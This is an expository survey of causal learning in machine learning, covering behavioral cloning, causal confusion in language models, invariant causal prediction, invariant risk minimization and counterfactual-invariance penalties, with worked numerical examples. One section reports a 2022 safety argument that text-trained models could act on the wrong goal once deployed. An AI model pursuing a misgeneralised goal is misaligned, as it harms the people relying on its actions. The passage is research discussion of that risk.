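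Chen and colleagues also prove that the expert's rule can still be well defined when features influence one another. But a feature that mixes a cause with a nuisance variable raises a different problem. Let *p* be 1 if a pedestrian is ahead and *l* be 1 if the brake light is on, and suppose the network receives only *p* + *l* and *p* − *l*. The sum is 1 both for a pedestrian with the light off and for an empty road with the light on. The difference is 0 both for an empty road with the light off and for a pedestrian with the light on. Keeping both features reveals the pedestrian but also the light, so no subset of the features isolates the pedestrian.

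De Haan and colleagues tested this kind of mixing on MountainCar by applying a fixed random rotation to the position, velocity and previous action. The information was the same, but each new feature could blend all three. They then ran the search with 30 episodes of policy execution or 20 expert queries. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Search | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
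| Policy execution | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries | −140 | −165 |

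## Can a model trained only on recordings learn causal structure?

De Haan and colleagues could run their policies or question the expert. A large language model does neither for most of its training, when it learns to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text. In 2022, some AI safety researchers argued that such a model would remain causally confused however much text it learned from. They expected the confusion to become apparent when people used the model to act, because its actions would create situations that the text didn't cover. They also warned that the model might then pursue the wrong goal.

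### Shorts, ice cream and sun

In one example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out. The records show clothing and purchases but not the weather. When people wear shorts, they buy ice cream 90 percent of the time if it is sunny and 25 percent of the time if it isn't.

Suppose also that clothing has no effect on purchases, and that people wear shorts on 80 percent of sunny days and 20 percent of other days. A seaside town is sunny on 50 percent of days, and a mountain town on 10 percent.

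| Records | Sunny days | Ice cream on days with shorts | Ice cream if everyone had to wear shorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside town | 50% | 77% | 57.5% |
| Mountain town | 10% | 45% | 31.5% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 30% | 66% | 44.5% |

Suppose engineers want to use the model in the mountain town, so they add a million days from there to a million from the seaside, without recording which town each day came from. The best prediction for a day with shorts is then 66 percent, which is too high for the mountains and too low for the seaside. Ten million days from each town would give the same result. To get the mountain town's 45 percent, the engineers would have to label the records by town or train on a mixture as cloudy as the mountain town. Even then, the model would be right about people who chose to wear shorts, but it would not give the 31.5 percent that would result from handing shorts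 to everyone.

This assumes that nothing else in the records reveals the weather. One critic objected that a neural network could infer a hidden variable from its other effects, such as sunscreen use. The skeptics answered that a model could hypothesize such variables but couldn't know which hypotheses were right without labels or interventions. That is true of causal effects in general, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies, but too strong for prediction. If people mention sunscreen on every sunny day and only then, those mentions are as useful for prediction as a weather record.

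### Replies to the argument

Critics also pointed out that text contains much more than records of clothes and purchases. It includes reports of experiments, causal claims such as "the moon causes tides", and warnings that correlation isn't causation. People also learn most of their science from books, without running their own controlled trials. The skeptics accepted that models would probably learn to imitate such discussions, and that this would take some causal reasoning. But they doubted that the reasoning would become robust at a reasonable scale, or that a model able to state a causal fact would use it in its other predictions.

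Some participants in this dispute thought that humans understand causes because babies experiment constantly, for example by dropping things. The critic replied that such play teaches basic physics, but not how to work out uncertain relationships among three or more variables, which people often get wrong unless someone has taught them.

Critics also replied that a model could represent both the cause and the correlate. It might first learn many correlations, then find a simple causal account that explains some of them, while still using the others for prediction. They cited evidence that image classifiers trained on misleading data already contain the reliable features, and that retraining only the last layer is enough to use them. The skeptics thought scaling might produce good causal models but considered this speculative. For them, the most important open question was whether further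 training could override the correlations a model had already learned.

If a model trained only on recordings could learn causal structure, online training, which uses data from the model's own deployment, might correct any remaining confusion. The skeptics answered that more training on the same prediction task might only teach the model the new location's correlations. In the example, its forecast would move from 66 to 45 percent, which would still be the wrong forecast for handing out shorts. They thought training on the results of the model's own actions would work better, but it might be slow, and the model could take a harmful action before its next update. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* similarly distinguishes P(X | Y), which a model learns from static internet data, from P(X | do(A)), which it needs when it interacts with the world.

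### When a model's own actions become evidence

A model that predicts an expert perfectly can still make mistakes when it acts in the expert's place. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, where each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. A model trained on them learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

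Now suppose the model has to choose. It has no information about the prize, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then treats this choice as though the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The model predicts a prize with certainty, and would have done the same after choosing box 2. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the factor for how the expert chooses:

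P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½ / (½ + ½) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call the first inference a *self-delusion*. Avoiding it requires knowing the causal structure, because it would be correct to be certain that the chosen box holds the prize if someone filled the boxes only after the choice and always put the prize in the chosen one.

The error gets worse over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing, treating that play as the expert's choice doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best rather than any particular other machine, because (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.75) = 2. Treating the play as an intervention cuts those odds to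 a third of their previous value (0.25 / 0.75). In one of three runs where the model made the mistake, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. In the three runs where the model treated its past choices as interventions, it chose machine 1 in 14 of the final 15 rounds.

Language models can make the same mistake. In an example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats its guess as reliable in later predictions. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the text already reveals what the writer knew.

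Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden variable shows what they would have done at each step. This resembles DAgger, but here even a model that already predicts the expert perfectly needs it. Recordings alone don't allow this training, because they don't show what would have happened after the model departs from them. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

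Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions and their results can replace the expert. A model that opened boxes at random would find the prize half the time. Records of those attempts would correct its forecast, but more recordings of the expert would not.

Retraining also fixes a problem that Douglas and colleagues illustrate with a card game. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, so two-thirds of winning games start with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond. Each time it retrains on its own winning games, its odds of starting with a diamond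 double, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1.

These results support the critics' hopes for online training, but only when the model gets feedback on the effects of its actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that retraining a language model on its own text, without such feedback, would just confirm its errors.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Recordings can also show someone running experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network by behavioral cloning on an expert who experimented on small simulated systems. Each system had five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as far as possible.

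In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, D had the strongest influence on E, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value. In another test with ten variables, the network received a cue marking the five that mattered. It learned to experiment on only those five, even when they formed a combination it had never seen.

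This is consistent with the impossibility results, which concern data from a system that nobody has disturbed. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned from *passive* data, but the data weren't purely *observational* because they recorded experiments chosen by an expert. In the coin game, a recording of someone moving the wall would separate the coin model from the wall model no matter who watched it. The recordings also didn't have to reveal the test graphs, because they taught the network a procedure it could use to gather the facts about each new graph itself. When Lampinen and colleagues let the network only observe at test time, observation alone was not enough.

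Self-delusion was not a problem either, because the expert learned each graph from experiments that were also visible to the network. An expert who already knew the graph might have skipped the experiments, and a network trained on recordings of that expert would have had none to imitate.

Explanations can add information that the actions leave out. In one task, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so the recordings couldn't show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that the object was correct because of its shape. When later tests put the features on different objects, these networks tended to choose by shape, while networks trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

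Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four examples of experiments in which two of the three features mattered, then a new case that depended on the third. Chinchilla could generalize to the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This is direct evidence against the view that a text predictor can only repeat the causal facts it has read, though the causal systems in these tests were small and allowed few possible experiments.

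### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2022 skeptics were right that prediction alone leaves some causal questions unanswered, but their doubts about robust causal reasoning have held up less well. The best current models answer clearly posed causal questions almost perfectly when they can run experiments, though much less reliably when they have to work out what to test.

Causal knowledge that a model learned from text can mislead it when that knowledge conflicts with the data. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) attributes such knowledge to how scientific writers describe causes, not to experiments by the model. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models data about a drink's effect on health and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed.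 Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, so all three models were right in two of four cases. These models are now old, and models did better on every type of problem in the study when they could write code to analyze the data.

A model can also have the ability to use experimental evidence but follow a correlation instead. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated systems. In the 50 test systems, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated although raising X increased Y. The models had to predict the effect of setting X from a few records in their input:

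| Records in the input | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is unsurprising, since the observations alone didn't determine the effect. But in the second row, the models often followed the correlation even though they had relevant experiments. Deleting the observations from the input, with no retraining, largely restored the correct answers. This supports the critics' claim that a model can represent both the cause and the correlate, but it also shows that a model with this ability doesn't always use it. A model with 0.93 billion parameters still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 systems when its input mixed observations and experiments.

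The 41 correct answers call for some caution because raising X also increased Y in every training system. When Xun tested the models on systems where the effect could be negative, they predicted a positive effect in 96 percent of the negative cases. After retraining with both directions, the experiments-only model could identify the direction in systems like those in training, but it was still biased toward positive answers on the outside test.

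Larger models do better when someone tells them what to find out. In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents ran experiments on simulated systems with known causal structures. On questions that named the effect of interest, nine of 17 models scored at least 96 percent in their best setup. A harder task gave agents 15 experiments to repair a failing system with about 25 controls, such as a greenhouse or data center. To pass, an agent had to achieve at least 90 percent of the possible improvement and explain the cause well enough. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. Developers also train such agents on the results of the agents' own actions, so these scores don't show how well the agents would have done if trained only on recordings.

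The agents' experiments suggest what went wrong. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction about 90 percent of the time, but found a working repair in only about half of the cases, usually because they missed a second control or the right dose. That looks more like an incomplete search than causal confusion. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the right controls in the helpful direction only 44 percent of the time, and in some of these systems the recorded correlations pointed the wrong way. Keeping track of earlier results also mattered. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41 to 56 percent when it was given its full history instead of only its own notes. Chen and colleagues caution that it would take further controlled experiments to separate failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

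## Can several training environments replace interventions?

The ice-cream records become more useful if engineers label each day with its town and record the weather. Nobody has experimentally changed who wears shorts, but the towns' climates differ, which changes how often it is sunny without changing how people respond to the sun.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses such differences to find causes. It starts from the principle that a target, such as ice-cream purchases, has the same distribution in every environment when all of its direct causes take the same values, provided that nothing has changed the target's own mechanism. Everything else may change, including how common the causes are. A tax on ice cream in the mountain town would change the mechanism, because people there would respond differently to the same weather. The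 principle can also fail if the list of causes is incomplete, since a missing cause may be more common in one town than in the other.

### Invariant causal prediction

Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, tests every subset of the features. It accepts a subset if the target depends on those features in the same way in every environment. With two features, sun and shorts, there are four subsets:

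| Features | Days compared | Ice cream, seaside | Ice cream, mountain | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All days | 57.5% | 31.5% | No |
| Shorts | Days with shorts | 77% | 45% | No |
| Sun | Sunny days | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Sun and shorts | Sunny days with shorts | 90% | 90% | Yes |

The rates on days without sun also match, at 25 percent. The method returns the features that all accepted subsets share, which here is only the sun.

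If each test has at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a subset that is invariant, the answer contains only true causes with probability at least 95 percent. This is because the full set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and it passes at least 95 percent of the time. Whenever it passes, the answer must lie inside it, since the answer includes only features common to all accepted subsets. Errors in the other tests then can't add a false cause, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of subsets.

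Researchers don't have to know which variables differ between the environments, or why. They can create environments by splitting one dataset, as long as they don't split it by the target or anything the target influences, which would introduce selection bias. The basic guarantee also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

The answer may leave out true causes or even be empty. Suppose the second town had the seaside's weather but a dress code that made people wear shorts on randomly chosen days. Ice-cream sales would be 57.5 percent in both towns, so the empty subset would pass, and no feature would belong to every accepted subset. With only one environment, the answer is always empty. Two coin-game generators that made levels of different lengths but always put the coin at the wall wouldn't show whether the reward depends on the coin or the wall, because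 it would follow both in each environment.

Peters and colleagues prove that the method can recover every cause in linear models with Gaussian noise if the environments differ enough. The environments differ enough if, for each variable other than the target, one of them sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual average. A single extra environment is also enough if it randomly rescales or shifts the noise in all of those variables at once.

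Changing one cause is sometimes enough. Suppose A and B both cause the target, and A also causes B. If the noise in B changes, a subset without B generally fails because the target's distribution changes. A subset with B but not A generally fails too, because B now carries a different amount of information about A. Only subsets with both causes can pass, except for coincidental choices of the coefficients.

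The first condition excludes the usual average because of such coincidences. Suppose the target is A + B plus noise, and B is −A plus noise with the same variance as A. A's direct effect on the target cancels its effect through B, so setting A to 0, its average, leaves the target's distribution unchanged. Setting B to 0 also leaves it unchanged. The empty subset therefore passes in all three environments, and the method finds neither cause.

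### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every subset of features is impractical when there are many, and it makes little sense for images, because causal relationships hold between the things in a picture, not between its pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes training a network to find the stable features itself. In the paper's example, a classifier tells cows from camels by the background, because most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. If grass appears behind 80 percent of the cows from one country and 90 percent of those from another, the difference is evidence that grass is not a reliable sign of a cow.

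*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment at once. Among the representations that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest total training error. Solving this exactly is hard, so the practical version minimizes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment *e*, Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and *w* is a number that multiplies every prediction. If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of that error with respect to *w* is not zero and the penalty applies. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts.

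Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on colored images of handwritten digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces that task to two features, shape and color, each of which predicts a label of +1 or −1. Shape predicts the label correctly 75 percent of the time in every environment. Color does so 90 percent of the time in the first training environment, 80 percent in the second, and 10 percent in the test environment.

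If a predictor uses only color, the best prediction is ±0.8 in the first environment and ±0.6 in the second. For both together the best compromise is ±0.7, which is too weak in one and too strong in the other. If it uses only shape, the best prediction is ±0.5 in both. The errors below are half the average squared difference from the label:

| Predictor | Error, first environment | Error, second environment | Squared slope in each | Error in the test |
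|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color, ±0.7 | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.0049 | 1.305 |
| Shape, ±0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

Without the penalty, color has the lower loss, 0.51 compared with 0.75 for shape. Shape becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 24, because the penalty on color, 0.0098 × λ, is then larger than the 0.24 difference. Ordinary training would use both features but follow color whenever they disagree, and would therefore misclassify 90 percent of the test cases. IRM selects shape, and so does the practical version if λ is large enough.

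### Features that only look invariant

The practical version can also do worse than ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues show this by making shape right 90 percent of the time, and color right 80 and 75 percent of the time in the two training environments. Color is again right only 10 percent of the time in the test. They compare the exact version of IRM with the practical one, enforcing a slope of zero in the latter:

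| Method | Prediction when shape and color agree | Prediction when they disagree | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ±0.94 | ±0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | ±0.80 | ±0.80 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | ±0.96 | ±0.29 | 0.38 |

All three follow the shape when the features disagree, but with different confidence. The practical version's predictions are too strong when the features agree and too weak when they disagree. These errors cancel in the slope, which measures only whether all the predictions together should be stronger or weaker. They cancel for every reliability of the color, so even infinitely many training environments of this kind wouldn't expose the problem. This solution has a lower training error than the correct one, so the minimization selects it.

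*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a different weakness of exact IRM, assuming unlimited data from each environment. Suppose photographs have two background features, grass and sunlight, with equal amounts of noise. In one country, cow photographs average 3 for grass and 1 for sunlight. In another, they average 1 for grass and 3 for sunlight. The averages for camel photographs are the negatives of these. Each feature's reliability varies between the countries, but the sum averages 4 for cows in both, so the same classifier on that sum is optimal in both. IRM would therefore accept the sum as invariant. In a third country where cows averaged −3 for grass and −1 for sunlight, the sum would indicate the wrong animal.

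A third training environment where cows average 1 for both features would rule out the sum and every other combination of the two. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for observations that are a linear mixture of the underlying features. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, IRM's solution ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, some solution that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the correct one. Such a solution can even use *only* spurious features. Photographs with 1,000 spurious dimensions would therefore need at least 1,001 environments.

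Fewer environments can still help in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues simulated regression tasks with ten causal and ten non-causal features. With only three environments, IRM usually estimated the weights far more accurately than ordinary training did.

The prospects are worse in the nonlinear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs near the training data, and all the features elsewhere. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and one choice of how far "near" extends, it differs from the correct predictor on at most about one training example in 37 trillion, and the penalty is close to zero. But in an environment far enough from all the training ones, it matches the result of ordinary training on almost every input. If the spurious correlations reverse there strongly enough, it is almost always wrong. This proves that the objective can't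 exclude such a predictor, but it doesn't prove that training would find it. Training environments that covered the whole range of possible backgrounds would exclude it, but ordinary training should then work about as well.

### Do causal predictors transfer better?

These failures concern methods for finding the stable features. A researcher who already knew the causes could train on them directly. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether this helps on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task uses tabular data divided into domains, so researchers can train a model on some domains and test it on others.

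For each task, they consulted existing research and chose a strict list of features that almost certainly influence the target. They also made a longer list of *arguably causal* features. For predicting diabetes across racial groups, for example, the strict list has education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The longer one adds features such as obesity, which may be both a cause and an effect of diabetes. High blood pressure is on neither list because diabetes raises the risk of it.

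Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new ones. Models that used the longer causal list did at least as well as those that used the strict one in every task. In seven tasks, accuracy fell less from the training domains to the new ones with all the features than with the strict list. The drop was smaller with the strict list in only one task, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome. Adding even clear effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such effects.

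Methods designed to find invariant features didn't change the result. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and four related methods, these methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of six tasks.

The strict list does worse partly because it contains so little information. For predicting deaths in hospital, it has five of the 7,491 features. Lack of information is less of a problem for the longer list, which includes 39 of the 40 features in a sepsis task. But in 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy with the longer list dropped about as much between domains as accuracy with all the features, so the longer list showed no clear advantage in stability.

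**Misclassified causes.** Another possible explanation is that Nastl and Hardt put some features on the wrong list. They checked this by removing each feature from the strict list in turn, adding single features to the longer one, and trying 500 random subsets per task. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set were in a task about whether students answer a question correctly. All of them left out the skill that the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause. These checks make a single misplaced feature an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out a better subset, since even 25 features have about 34 million subsets.

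A more basic problem is that the tables may not contain all the causes, in which case the invariance principle gives no guarantee for the causes they do contain. The target's mechanism may also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

**Mild shifts.** The theory promises that a predictor based on all the causes has the best *worst-case* error when the other variables can change by any amount. If they change only a little, it may be better to use everything. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work through a model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. Every variable has noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the new population, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount *t*,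 while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. The average squared errors are:

| Shift *t* | All features | Both causes and the stable symptom | Both causes | First cause only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 11 |

The two causes alone predict better than the full set only when the shift exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations. Adding the stable symptom lowers that threshold to about 1.2, so the best invariant predictor in this example includes an effect of the disease.

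The last column shows what can happen with invariant causal prediction. If the training populations differ only in the first cause, every subset that contains that cause passes, and the method returns it alone. The answer is correct in that it contains only a true cause, but a predictor built on it does worst of all because the omitted cause also shifts.

Kostin and colleagues therefore propose keeping all the candidate subsets and using a few labeled examples from the new population to choose among them. They also train a model on those examples alone and use it if none of the candidates is competitive. In simulations of the skin-cancer model, four labeled examples were too few to reject the bad candidates reliably at medium shifts, while eight gave much lower errors. At large shifts, either number was enough to match the best invariant predictor's error of 0.50.

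They also prove that, even with unlimited training data, the number of labeled examples needed to choose reliably between two candidates grows in inverse proportion to the difference in their errors on the new population. Halving the difference about doubles the number of examples needed.

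## Why does the right debiasing penalty depend on causal direction?

The methods in the previous section compare several environments and don't require engineers to know which feature is misleading. Often, engineers have only one dataset but know which attribute the predictions should not depend on. For example, a program that scores restaurant reviews should not change its score when someone replaces "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food". A common remedy is to penalize the model during training when its predictions correlate with the attribute. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that this penalty has two natural versions and that the wrong one can make the problem worse. The right version depends mainly on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

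Let X be the text, Y the label, Z the attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction, and *f* the predictor. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been set to z and everything else had stayed the same. The predictor is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if *f*(X(z)) = *f*(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, apart from cases with probability zero. This condition compares different versions of the same text, but a dataset contains only one version of each, so we can't check it from the dataset alone. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of invariance that show up in ordinary data.

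### Splitting the text

They divide X into three parts. Z has no influence on the first, called the Z-free part. Z influences the second, but it has no causal link with Y. The third, shared part has causal links with both Z and Y. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the Z-free part. Engineers don't have to describe these parts in words, which would be very hard for something like tone or writing quality.

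In one of the paper's examples, Y is whether readers voted a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. People vote after reading, so the text causes the label. The topic of the review might belong to the Z-free part. The length of the review might belong to the shared part, because enthusiastic reviewers may write in more detail, which helps readers.

In another example, Y is the star rating that accompanies a movie review, and Z is the movie's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the text. Researchers call this the *anti-causal* direction, because the model predicts a cause from its effect. The name "Adam Sandler" would belong to the shared part if he tended to appear in good comedies and in bad movies of other genres.

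Confounding or selection may also link Y and Z. Product type is a confounder if book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers and their reviews also get more helpful votes. Selection links genre and rating if a dataset includes only movies with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror movies do. The association is *purely spurious* if, once Z and the Z-free part of the text are known, the rest of the text adds no information about Y.

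### From graphs to penalties

An invariant predictor uses only the Z-free part, so whatever that part is independent of, the prediction is too. The rule of blocked paths then gives the three cases of Theorem 3.2:

- If the label causes the text, every open path between the Z-free part and Z passes through Y, and knowing Y blocks it. The prediction must be independent of Z *given Y*.
- If the text causes the label and a confounder links Y and Z, the path is Z-free part → Y ← confounder → Z. Y is a collider, so the path is blocked as long as Y is unknown. The prediction must be independent of Z *outright*.
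- If the text causes the label and selection links Y and Z, the path is Z-free part → Y → selection ← Z. Every case in the dataset has passed the selection, which opens the path, and knowing Y blocks it again. The prediction must be independent of Z *given Y*. This case also requires a purely spurious association, because knowing Y could otherwise open another path through the shared part.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) derives the same conditions from a more general rule, which is to hold fixed whatever an analyst would adjust for when estimating the effect of Z on the prediction. In the movie example, a confounder of genre and rating affects the text only through the rating, so the analyst should adjust for the rating. The analyst should not adjust for helpful votes, because they are a consequence of the text.

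When Y and Z each have two values, the two conditions correspond to two penalties:

- Marginal penalty: MMD(P(*f*(X) | Z = 0), P(*f*(X) | Z = 1))
- Conditional penalty: MMD(P(*f*(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(*f*(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(*f*(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(*f*(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1))

MMD, or *maximum mean discrepancy*, is a distance between two distributions. It is the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, among all functions in a chosen class of smooth functions. With the class that Veitch and colleagues use, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. For a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1, it is proportional to the difference between the two rates of 1s. Training minimizes the usual prediction loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight λ.

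### The same predictor under both penalties

Suppose half of the movie reviews are favorable (Y = 1), half are of comedies (Z = 1), and Y equals Z in only 30 percent of cases. An invariant predictor predicts the opinion correctly 80 percent of the time, whatever the genre. Among comedies, 30 percent of the reviews are favorable, so the predictor outputs 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Among other movies, the probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. This difference of 0.24 arises only because the comedies got worse reviews, but the marginal penalty still counts it against the predictor, while the conditional penalty is zero.

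The reverse happens when the text causes the label. Suppose half of the positive and half of the negative product reviews are well written, and the predictor outputs 1 for those. Because product type influences both sentiment and votes, positive reviews (Z = 1) are voted helpful 50 percent of the time if well written and 10 percent otherwise, while negative reviews are voted helpful 90 percent of the time if well written and 50 percent otherwise. The predictor is right 70 percent of the time.

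| Rate at which the invariant predictor outputs 1 | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text: all reviews | 38% | 62% |
| Label causes text: reviews with Y = 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Label causes text: reviews with Y = 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Text causes label: all reviews | 50% | 50% |
| Text causes label: reviews with Y = 1 | 83% | 64% |
| Text causes label: reviews with Y = 0 | 36% | 17% |

In the lower half of the table, the marginal penalty is zero but the conditional penalty is not. Positive reviews rarely get a helpful vote in this dataset, so those that do are especially likely to be well written.

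The wrong penalty may also push a network to use the attribute it was supposed to ignore. In the movie example, a predictor that has only the opinion signal and ignores genre can satisfy the marginal condition only by making its output unrelated to the opinion, which leaves it right half the time. A predictor that uses genre can do better by following the opinion signal but changing 19 percent of its 0s to 1s for comedies and 19 percent of its 1s to 0s for other movies, chosen by some irrelevant detail of the text. It would then output 1 half the time in both groups and be right 70 percent of the time, but changing only the genre would flip its answer for 19 percent of reviews. Without any penalty, the most accurate predictor would have given the same answer for both genres, although its confidence in a favorable answer would have been 63 percent for comedies and 90 percent for other movies.

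Resampling the data until Y and Z are unrelated would avoid the choice between penalties for the movie reviews, because the invariant predictor would then output 1 for half the reviews in each genre. It would not work for the product reviews. After resampling, 60 percent of the positive reviews and 40 percent of the negative ones would be well written, so both penalties would now count against the correct predictor. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) warn of this kind of problem in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They find that balancing often fails to remove only the unwanted dependence, and that it can interfere with penalties.

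### Experiments with text

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In a synthetic test, they assigned each review a random bit Z and encoded the bit in the text by adding one of two nonsense suffixes to very common words such as "the". They then selected reviews so that the bit matched the score in 30 percent of cases. Because they had added the suffixes themselves, they could swap them to produce the exact counterfactual version of each review.

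Because the score comes before the text here, the conditional penalty should be the right one. With each penalty at its best setting, the conditional penalty reduced predicted label flips to 1.4 percent of reviews, compared with 2.8 percent for the marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities more stable, but accuracy on ordinary reviews was then very low.

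A second test used real reviews, with sentiment as Z and the star rating as a proxy for it. The network predicted helpful votes in the causal task and whether the product had a "Clothing" tag in the anti-causal task, where the kind of product influences what people write about it. The researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The matching penalty made the network less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made it more sensitive in the tag task, as in the movie example. Swapping adjectives produces only rough counterfactuals, because the rest of the review still expresses the original sentiment.

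They also changed how often Y and Z matched, from 30 percent in training to as much as 80 percent in the test data. Networks trained without a penalty lost accuracy steadily, and in the helpfulness task they ended up worse than chance. Networks trained with the matching penalty held up best, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set because they no longer used the correlation.

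The last test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Second sentences with a negation such as "not" are much more often labeled as contradictions. The people who wrote the second sentences had been told which label to aim for, so the label causes the text. Pairs were grouped by their label and whether the second sentence has a negation. The conditional penalty greatly raised accuracy in the worst group and barely reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When weighted too heavily, the conditional penalty made the network give every pair the same label, which reduces accuracy in the worst group to zero.

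### Performance in new domains

Invariance would be less useful if it only helped a network pass such tests. Theorem 4.2 links it to performance elsewhere. Two domains are *causally compatible* if they share a causal graph and have the same overall frequency of each label, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in the selection rule. The theorem concerns the invariant predictor with the lowest squared error or log loss in training. That predictor is also the best invariant predictor in every causally compatible domain, if one of these conditions holds:

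- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
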